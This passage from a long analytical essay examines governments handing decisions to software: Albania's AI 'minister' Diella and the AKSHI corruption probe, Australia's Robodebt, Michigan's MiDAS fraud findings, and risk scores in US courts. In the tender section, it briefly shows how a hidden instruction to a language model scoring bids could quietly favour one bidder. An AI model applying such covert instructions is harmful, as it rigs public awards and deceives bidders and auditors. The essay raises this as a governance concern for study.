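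Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, objected in an interview with DW that a minister must be accountable to citizens and an algorithm cannot be. He added that Albanian law does not define who is legally accountable for an AI system's actions. The opposition called the decree unconstitutional, and the Democratic Party said it would challenge the decree in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*.

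Parliament met on 18 September to debate the government's programme. Rama used part of his time to play a video of the avatar giving a speech that included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker cut the debate short. Fortune (2025) reports that the session lasted 25 minutes and that the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber while the opposition boycotted the vote. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the avatar had served as a distraction because the opposition debated it instead of the programme.

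The opposition also asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. The decree makes Rama politically responsible, but a prosecutor would still need to find a person who had tampered with the system or knowingly ignored its faults.

Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the virtual minister uses, had to sue people and institutions in the only lawsuit over it so far. She says she agreed to a year's use on the e-Albania website and never to a ministerial role. She is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama for €1 million, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). The government says her claim has no basis.

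### What Diella has decided

No public evidence shows that Diella has awarded a tender or scored a bid. In October 2025 the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW that it was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". Shehu found the same in February 2026. That month, a summit in Dubai gave Diella an award for innovation in government. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described its work on tenders as a future task, and noted that the government had not fully explained how it would oversee them.

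The government's own announcements are consistent with this, though their dates are confusing. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the government aimed to bring AI into procurement. The headline of the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* gives the target as "next autumn", which a reader in September could take to mean autumn 2026, but the date in the text is autumn 2027.

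The later date is much more plausible, given what Rama said two months afterwards. On 17 November he presented a new model in which a central body buys on behalf of ministries. Technology will support every step, but people will still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. It would give each company a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect paperwork from different offices.

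He also said that technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids would all be "under Diella's supervision". This fits oddly with human decision-making, since most governments talk about people supervising the software. How much control officials keep will depend largely on what happens when they disagree with the system. If they have to justify every departure from Diella's assessment to a superior, they may overrule it as rarely as the clerks in the Polish job centres overruled their program.

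Diella's visible work as a minister has mainly been making appearances. It "presented" the November model in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, and Rama announced that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

Rama may never have intended to give up the decision, which would explain the delay and support the view that leaders like to keep consequential decisions for themselves. Or he may have announced the system far too early, since procurement systems take years to build. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

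Judging by his own figures, ordinary reforms seem to have already achieved a good deal. Contracts negotiated directly with a company, without a competition, fell from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU. But a rigged tender can still look competitive in these figures, for example if officials agree on the winner beforehand and two other companies submit bids that are bound to lose.

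### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court placed senior AKSHI officials, including the director and her deputy, under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. IntelliNews summarises the fullest account, which is by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists.

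Prosecutors also suspect that kidnappers threatened a technology entrepreneur with death in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that eight people are accused. Two businessmen whom prosecutors accuse of creating the group initially escaped arrest, but police caught one in late August 2026, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026).

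These are still allegations. By mid-August prosecutors had charged the two officials and two owners of technology companies but had not indicted anyone. Rama said "we have to wait and see", according to Koha. The contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone tampered with the system. A New York Times article, which Alfapress republished as *Diella's creators accused of corruption*, quotes one academic who found the case somewhat encouraging because the government had not interfered with the investigation.

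The allegations are still a useful test of Rama's promise. If Diella had been evaluating AKSHI's bids impartially, nobody could have bribed it with a wine box full of cash, and an official who wanted a kickback would have had less influence to sell. But the entrepreneur in the alleged kidnapping was a competitor who had appealed against the results, and he would have been just as easy to threaten. The people best placed to adjust the software would have been AKSHI's managers, who are now under investigation.

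### Who sets the weights

A simplified tender shows how much those adjustments could matter. Two companies bid to build a database. The cheaper bid gets 100 marks for price, the more expensive one gets proportionally fewer, and an evaluator marks each bid's quality out of 100.

| | Price | Price marks | Quality marks | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
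| Company A | €1 million | 100 | 60 | 84 | 76 |
| Company B | €1.25 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A wins if price counts for more than half of the score, and B wins if it counts for less. So whoever sets the weight after seeing the bids chooses the winner, even if the evaluator is honest. Buyers can prevent this by publishing the weights before anyone bids.

Publishing the weights is not enough if a language model marks quality, because the model also follows instructions that bidders may never see. If an instruction to value experience with state computer systems added 15 marks to B's quality score, B would win by 86 to 84 even with price counting for 60%, and the published weights would still look fair. An expert reviewing the recommendation would read a sensible argument about B's experience. To notice the problem, the expert would need to see the instruction and know who wrote it.

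Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, worries that someone could change the code or corrupt the training data to favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. A well-run system would leave one, because it would log every change and keep old bids so that an outside auditor could run them again. The Albanian government says Diella's decisions will be auditable. How useful an audit would be depends on whether the auditor is independent of the prime minister, who is responsible for Diella and to whom AKSHI reports.

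The four tasks in the original plan raise the same problem earlier in the process. A rule that bidders must already have completed a €5 million contract for the state could exclude everyone except one established supplier. An official would still make the final decision, as the government promises, but would have only one company to choose from. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the official would have formal authority over the award, but whoever drafted the eligibility rule would have real authority.

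Corrupt officials can write such rules without AI, but software can spread the effects further. An official who marks bids by hand can favour a friend only in the tenders he handles, whereas someone who edits the instructions of a national system can favour the friend in every tender. Centralisation also helps honest auditors, because one set of instructions is easier to inspect than the private judgements of hundreds of officials. So a central AI system could make procurement less corrupt or more corrupt, depending on who controls its instructions and who is allowed to read them.

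Calling the system incorruptible could also make its decisions harder to challenge. One expert quoted in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* thought the appointment reflected the idea that the machine is perfect, so nobody can go against its decisions. A losing bidder who suspects a bribe can accuse an official, but if judges and journalists come to believe that software cannot be biased, the bidder will have a harder time getting anyone to look at the software's instructions.

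### Romania's AI adviser

Romania had made a similar announcement two and a half years earlier. In March 2023 its government introduced Ion as the world's first AI adviser to a government, meant to analyse and summarise what Romanians wanted. Kayser-Bril reports that the prime minister's live "dialogue" with Ion later turned out to have been staged, and that Ion's website stopped responding in early 2025. Even if Ion had worked, ministers would still have made the decisions, because it was meant only to inform them.

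Neither government appears to have handed any decision to its AI system, despite the publicity. Authorities in Australia and Michigan did automate decisions about people's benefits, without appointing an AI minister, so announcements are a poor guide to what governments have delegated.

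## Automated benefit decisions in Australia and Michigan

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government told roughly 433,000 people that they owed money for benefits they had received. In the US state of Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS issued fraud findings against unemployed people for nearly two years. In both places a finding could take effect without an official deciding the case, so both governments had delegated the decision.

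Both systems applied fixed rules to income records. They were not AI in the modern sense, and could not read a payslip or learn from their mistakes. A good language model would probably have identified why the records differed, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often modern AI would be wrong. The two cases are better evidence of how institutions behave. Officials automated these decisions to save money and get through more cases, not because the software had better judgement than their staff. They would have the same reasons to use a much better system.

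### How Robodebt created a debt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the more they earn, the less they receive. The tax office holds income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services put the two together:

1. The system took a person's income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the period, which gave an assumed income for each fortnight.
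2. It compared that with what the person had reported at the time, looking for possible overpayments.
3. If it found one, the person had to send in enough information to explain the difference.
4. If they did not, the department determined that they owed a debt. It could collect the money from their later benefits, their tax refund or their bank account.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other 13. While on the benefit she correctly reports that she earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. To simplify the real rules, say that claimants may earn A$100 a fortnight and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The system then calculates that she should have received only

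550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100

a fortnight. That makes an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, so she gets a demand for A$5,850. In fact she owes nothing.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed the scheme's data, writes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Averaging was particularly bad for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Whiteford told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he thought "they can't possibly have done that" when he first suspected the method in 2017.

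Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a legal blog. At that rate, reviewing 433,000 people would have taken more than 21 years. An officer who found a mismatch could ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to provide the evidence themselves, which could mean finding payslips from five years earlier. In effect, the system's decision stood unless the recipient vetoed it, and someone who had moved house and missed the letter could not do so.

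### Warnings, a court case and two settlements

Government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. An outside law firm reached a similar view in 2018, but the department left the firm's advice in draft. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept using averaging on everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme also outlasted several inquiries by oversight bodies.

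According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019. That month, lawyers filed a class action, and the government conceded in a separate test case that it could not base a debt on averaging alone.

The class action reached a first settlement in 2021. The government promised to withdraw A$1.763 billion in debts and refund the A$751 million it had collected from 381,000 people, and paid a further A$112 million. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

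A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, then uncovered much more about what officials had known. Its July 2023 final report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by barnoldlaw. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, thought it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been" in whether the scheme was legal, according to Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

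The new evidence reopened the class action. Lawyers added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which means that officials abused their power and either knew they were acting unlawfully or didn't care whether they were. In June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved a further A$548.5 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of that as compensation, an average of A$3,800 each before the company that funded the case takes its A$35 million commission. For the first time, people who became mentally ill after a victim's death can also claim.

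The government has paid or agreed to pay about A$1.4 billion in the two Robodebt settlements and refunds, and roughly half of that is money it should never have collected. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the settlements and the withdrawn debts, which nobody had owed.

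### Fraud findings in Michigan

MiDAS searched unemployment claims, some dating back to 2007, for inconsistencies. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 it ran "without human backup", according to Government Technology. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, who had a part-time job and had to report her pay every week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she divided each payment by two. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week, so the figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name, and learned the details of the claim against her only at the end.

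Fraud is a more serious finding than overpayment because it requires intent, and a mismatch between two numbers cannot show what Martin intended.

The state later reviewed its findings in two batches. Figures for the first come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), and figures for the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

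| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| The computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 (by May 2017) | 6,872 | 48% |

Staff involvement seems to have helped, although the staff may have had easier cases. The table also leaves out any accusations that staff rejected at the time. But nearly half of the fraud findings they helped make were still wrong. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's quarterly wages. Michigan's staff were therefore letting through much the same mistake that Australia would automate in 2015, which suggests that adding a person to the process is not enough.

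The University of Michigan (2024) estimates that the state wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The reviews suggest a slightly lower total of about 34,000, assuming the rate in the second batch held for all of the roughly 28,000 cases.

Claimants sued in both federal and state courts. The federal case ended in 2017 with a settlement whose terms included an end to fraud findings made by computer alone, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In the state case, Michigan argued that people could not sue it for damages, but the state's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2022. Michigan then agreed to pay $20 million, which the claimants had waited nearly nine years to receive.

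### Why both governments delegated

Both systems began as ways to improve a budget. Australia's social services minister proposed Robodebt as a budget measure in 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that Michigan's governor signed a law in 2011 that cut unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and paid for fraud-detection software. The recession had greatly increased claims, and years later old cases still made up a third of the agency's workload. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, David Blanchard, a lawyer for the claimants, described the result as "balancing the books on the backs of Michigan's poorest and jobless."

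The agencies also had little to lose from errors. When someone paid a false debt without contesting it, the agency gained money. The loss from an error (*L* in the earlier formula for when review is worthwhile) was then negative, so the agency had no financial reason to check its findings, however high the error rate.

Most people had little ability to fight these decisions. Robodebt collected an average of about A$2,000 from each person who paid, and a lawyer can easily cost that much. Michigan Public (2015) reports that a Michigan claimant named Patterson paid a lawyer $2,000 he had set aside for his taxes before a judge found no evidence of fraud. State auditors found that in 2014 the Michigan agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000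 Of Fraud* (2017).

A low number of appeals can then look like proof that a system works. If 95 of every 100 people with a false debt pay it or miss the deadline to appeal, managers see five complaints and may conclude that the other 95 debts were correct.

### Who put people back in charge

Pressure to restore human decisions came mainly from outside the agencies. In Michigan, the radio report about Patterson appeared on 24 July 2015, two weeks before the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide alone. The timing suggests that publicity helped, but lawyers were already pressing the agency. The auditors' findings exposed the damage, but they were published in 2016, too late to have prompted the change. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Congressman Sander Levin then used the 93% figure to demand a review of all the remaining cases.

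In Australia, critics drew publicity for three years but did not stop the scheme. The tribunal could cancel only one debt at a time, so the department could accept each loss and keep the scheme running. That would be harder after a loss in the Federal Court, because a ruling on averaging would apply to everyone.

These cases fit poorly with the claim that institutions protect their authority. Both governments replaced the judgement of the officers who handled cases with software that was plainly worse at the job. But ministers and senior officials gave up nothing they cared about. They still chose the rule, and in Australia they defended it for years against lawyers, tribunal members and the public. A leader who would never let a computer launch a missile may readily let one decide that a stranger owes A$5,850. So the claim is more convincing for decisions that leaders make themselves than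 for the thousands that their staff make on their behalf.

The evidence also only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that keeping control is worthwhile. Australia paid heavily for dropping its checks, but the largest settlement came 11 years after the scheme began, and the ministers who had counted the savings never had to fund it.

### Australia's planned law

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language where they use automation, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also called for a body with the power to audit these systems. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle in November 2023. In July 2026 it was still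 planning to develop the framework, under the attorney-general (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

The Australian government kept automating decisions in the meantime. For most of a year, an automated tool determined how much home support older Australians received, and staff could not override results they thought were wrong, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). After complaints, an ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only to results that are "clearly incorrect". In October the employment department confirmed that it would resume some severe automated penalties for welfare recipients, which it had begun suspending more than two years earlier because of errors in its IT system, Brookes (2026) reports in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance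 reboot*. The department promised IT changes and better training, but advocates said it had not shown that the problems were fixed.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would ban unlawful automation, generally keep software from making discretionary judgements, and require that people can override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them.

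The ban would probably not have stopped Robodebt, which was already unlawful and which officials ran against legal advice. Human overrides may not help much either, given Michigan's results. The register and the audits look more useful, because an outsider who saw the averaging step written down could have shown with simple arithmetic that it was wrong. A smaller change, already law, requires organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

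### When the software learns its own rule

Publishing the rule is less helpful if the software has learned it from data. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to assess risk in Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age, as Mark and Morison (2025) note in *Governing AI Decision-Making*. The model flags requests for advance payments that are likely to be fraudulent, and staff decide what to do with them. The model largely determines which claims officials treat with suspicion, even though the department formally only consults it. Those claimants may wait longer for money even if officials find nothing wrong.

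Checking such a model takes more than working through one woman's payslips, as was possible with Robodebt. An auditor would need the outcomes of thousands of claims, including some the model did not flag, to see how often it is wrong and whether it singles out particular groups. Agencies are often reluctant to release such information. Mark and Morison report that France's family benefits agency at first refused to disclose the code it uses to score claimants, arguing that releasing it would "give fraudsters the keys". The Dutch government kept the indicators in a welfare-fraud system called SyRI secret until a court struck the system down in 2020, partly because it was opaque.

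## Risk scores in criminal courts

A risk score in an American criminal court has no effect until a judge acts on it, unlike the automated findings in Australia and Michigan. The score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and judges consult it when they set bail or choose a sentence. These courts are a good place to study software that only advises, because researchers can check later whether a released defendant returned to court or was arrested again.

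Most of the evidence dates from before 2025 and concerns simple tools. In their research review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one tool in use that relies on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most of the others apply older statistical methods to a short list of facts.

### From a criminal record to a score

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, helps judges decide whether someone who has just been arrested can go free until trial or must first deposit money with the court. It uses the person's age and facts about their criminal record, mainly earlier convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing a hearing and the risk of a new crime on six-level scales, and adds a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime.

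The tool's designers seem to have taken its weights from a statistical analysis of past cases and rounded them to whole numbers. For example, if a pending charge multiplied the odds of missing a hearing by 1.2 in those cases, and a recent missed hearing multiplied them by 2.1, the tool would add one point for the first and two for the second. A clerk could work out the total on paper.

A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. It also reflects local considerations, such as a county's resources and tolerance for misbehaviour, so two counties could give the same person identical scores but opposite recommendations. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, and could accept, change or ignore the advice.

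Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that pretrial tools have AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to offend (or miss court) than to one who does not. Given one defendant of each kind, the tools rank the pair correctly about two times in three, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

The outcomes these tools predict are messy too. PBS Wisconsin describes a man in Dane County who missed his 10 a.m. sentencing because he thought it was in the afternoon. He turned up later that day, and the court dropped its plan to issue a warrant. Dane County judge Nicholas McNamara complained that some people treat a risk assessment like "a crystal ball that works".

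### State v. Loomis

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, is the leading case on how judges may use risk scores. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

Before sentencing Loomis, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. It rates the risk of misconduct before trial, any new crime and violent crime, each on a scale of one to ten. Loomis was rated high risk on all three. The judge mentioned this when ruling out probation, and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

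Loomis appealed, partly because the company that makes COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret. He could check the answers to 21 questions about his past, which included 12 earlier arrests, but not how the program weighed them. The court upheld his sentence and set these rules:

- A judge may consider a score along with other evidence, for example when setting the conditions of supervision.
- The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
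- It may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community.
- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
- The report containing the score must also contain written warnings.

The warnings tell the judge that COMPAS's method is secret, that its scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. They also say that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

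Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers, yet had refused a brief from the company.

These limits are hard to enforce because they depend on what went on in the judge's mind. Loomis's judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may well have been right, since the file also showed the arrests and the earlier failures on supervision. But a judge whom the score had swayed could sincerely say the same thing. Researchers can measure a score's influence only by comparing many cases.

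### What better predictions could achieve

In theory, courts had a lot to gain from risk scores. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases and simulated letting it choose whom to detain. In their 2018 results, crime fell by up to 24% with no increase in the jail population, as Stevenson and Doleac (2019) note in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Alternatively, the city could have detained about 42% fewer people with no increase in crime.

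Such simulations are difficult because when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing strict and lenient judges who handled similar cases. If one judge releases 80% of defendants and another releases 90%, the extra people the second judge releases show roughly how the first judge's borderline detainees would have behaved.

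Experiments with ordinary people also favour algorithms, though less clearly. In one study, people without legal training predicted reoffending about as well as software did. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated that result but found that algorithms predicted better on three other sets of cases. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. That is closer to how judges work, since they may not hear about a mistaken release until months later and can never observe a mistaken detention.

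Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges can use information missing from the software's data, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo. But judges may also be tired, or react to things that predict very little, such as the defendant's demeanour. Whether the useful information outweighs these sources of error is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between judges.

### Judges who set the advice aside

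Kentucky made its risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. The economist Megan Stevenson later examined more than a million criminal cases from the state and found that the law substantially changed the bail judges set, but only slightly raised the share of defendants released. The change then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and crimes before trial also rose slightly, although the simulations had predicted that more defendants could be released without such increases.

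Virginia began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. It wanted judges to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and to have the option of giving high-risk sex offenders longer sentences. Nonviolent offenders who scored below a cutoff got a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. Offenders just above and just below the cutoff were nearly identical, but only those below it got the recommendation, so Stevenson and Doleac could measure its effect by comparing the two groups.

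The recommendation made imprisonment 6 percentage points less likely and sentences about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and they appeared to use the scores less over time. The overall imprisonment rate for nonviolent offenders did not change, because harsher sentences for people with high scores offset the lighter ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no solid evidence that reoffending fell.

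Judges who depart from recommendations are not always exercising careful judgement. In Harris County, Texas, judges departed from the pretrial service's recommendations for release as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*. A federal judge found the county's cash-bail system unconstitutional, and an appeals court agreed that the system's procedures had made individual decisions arbitrary in practice.

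### Judges who followed it for some defendants

In Virginia, judges tended to be more lenient with young defendants than the advice called for. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so young defendants get high scores, but judges have traditionally punished them less because they consider them less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that using the scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

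Judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high score. The scores did not detectably widen racial gaps across the state, but the gaps did grow in the courts where judges responded to the scores most. They grew there partly because black defendants had higher scores on average and partly because of this uneven leniency.

Wealth may matter in a similar way. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* summarises an experiment in which judges read descriptions of invented defendants, and some judges also saw an estimated risk of reoffending. Among affluent defendants, the estimate cut the chance of imprisonment from 59.5% to 44.4%. Among poorer ones, it raised the chance from 45.8% to 61.2%. The estimate turned a 14-percentage-point gap against affluent defendants into a 17-point gap against poorer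 ones. Judges may behave differently with real defendants.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran online experiments in which laypeople made simulated bail decisions. Seeing a risk score led participants to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, such as the defendant's freedom. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites this work as evidence that software can change how people weigh evidence and responsibility. Judges have more experience and more settled habits than the participants, so the effect in court could well be smaller.

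A score may also protect a judge from blame. Virginia's tool for sex offenders could only recommend raising the upper limit of a sentence, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall after the state introduced it. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that sentences may have fallen because a low score made judges less likely to be blamed for leniency.

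### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence on how advice affects a judge comes from a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County. Staff gave the judge the printout when the case number was even and withheld it when the number was odd. Cases received their numbers in order of arrival, so the two groups should have been alike. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the interim data. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

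| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The advice increased how often the judge agreed with the tool by 5.6 percentage points, though given the size of the trial, the increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. The overall use of cash bail barely changed.

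Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the judge made fewer mistakes. They counted it as a mistake to impose cash bail on someone who would have behaved well if released without it, or to release someone who then misbehaved. Nobody can observe the first kind directly, but randomisation offers a way round this. Let *q* be the unknown share of defendants who would behave well if released, *g* the share whom the judge released and who did behave well, and *b* the share whom the judge released and who did not. Then

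share of mistakes = (*q* − *g*) + *b*.

On average, *q* is the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's mistakes from the other's. They can therefore tell whether the advice helped without knowing how many mistakes the judge made in total, and they found that it made no significant difference.

The trial assigned cases for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, but an early analysis covered only one judge, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). A more trusting judge might have followed the tool much more often. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, where the researchers recorded all the information judges had when they decided. That should make it easier to separate what the tool adds from what judges already know.

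### Whether overrides improve decisions

In Dane County, the judge seems to have been right to disagree with the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following its recommendation every time would have produced significantly more mistakes about missed hearings and violent crime than the judge made, with or without the advice. In particular, more people would have been given cash bail when they did not need it. The local formula may be partly responsible, because a county that tolerates little misbehaviour will get recommendations for bail even if the underlying predictions are good.

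Other evidence is much less favorable to judges. In a 2023 working paper, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked and reacted less to striking details. An average over all the judges would hide this minority's better decisions.

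Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often override risk scores, but that little evidence yet shows when doing so helps. Green would require agencies to produce such evidence before they adopt an algorithm. Courts mostly introduced scores before studying them.

Judges sometimes override a recommendation for reasons other than prediction. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think that prison would be unjust. In the published version of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people. Crime figures alone can't show whether that would have been an improvement, because the answer depends on the purpose of punishment.

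### How much real authority moved

American courts kept the formal authority to decide, and the measured shift in real authority was small. Kokotajlo's example of a child king and his vizier suggests testing who holds real authority by counting who prevails when the two disagree. The Dane County trial allows a version of this test. The judge would have disagreed with the tool in 30.1% of cases without its advice, and disagreed in 24.5% with it. If the advice never pushed the judge away from the tool's view, it changed the judge's mind in about 19% of disagreements, and the judge prevailed in the rest. In Virginia, a recommendation to divert someone near the cutoff changed whether that person was imprisoned in about 1 case in 17.

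The clerks in the Polish job centres, who almost never overrode their program, had supervisors to fear, but judges do not have to explain to a manager why they departed from a risk score. Stevenson and Doleac expect scores to remain a weak way of controlling judges unless judges face a real penalty for deviating from them. A legislature could therefore shift a lot of authority to the software just by making judges explain every override, even though judges would still sign the decisions.

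In Kentucky, recommendations affected bail decisions even when the predictions behind them stayed the same. Part of the authority that judges lost therefore went to the officials who decided what to recommend at each level of risk, rather than to the software that estimated the risk.

Language models could have more influence than a score from one to six. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge with a language model also produced worse decisions, but they used a model from 2024 or earlier and did not test giving its advice to a judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that machine learning tends to improve most on older methods when the data include text, audio or video. A current model could read the police report and the hearing transcript, which would give it some of the information that only the judge used to have. Better software may still not predict crime very well. Stevenson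 and Doleac built their own tool for Virginia, and even under ideal conditions it explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

The rule in *Loomis* requires the judge to name other factors that independently support the sentence. A language model, unlike a bar chart of risk scores, could write this explanation for the judge to read out, listing the defendant's record, the harm to the victim and the failed periods of supervision.

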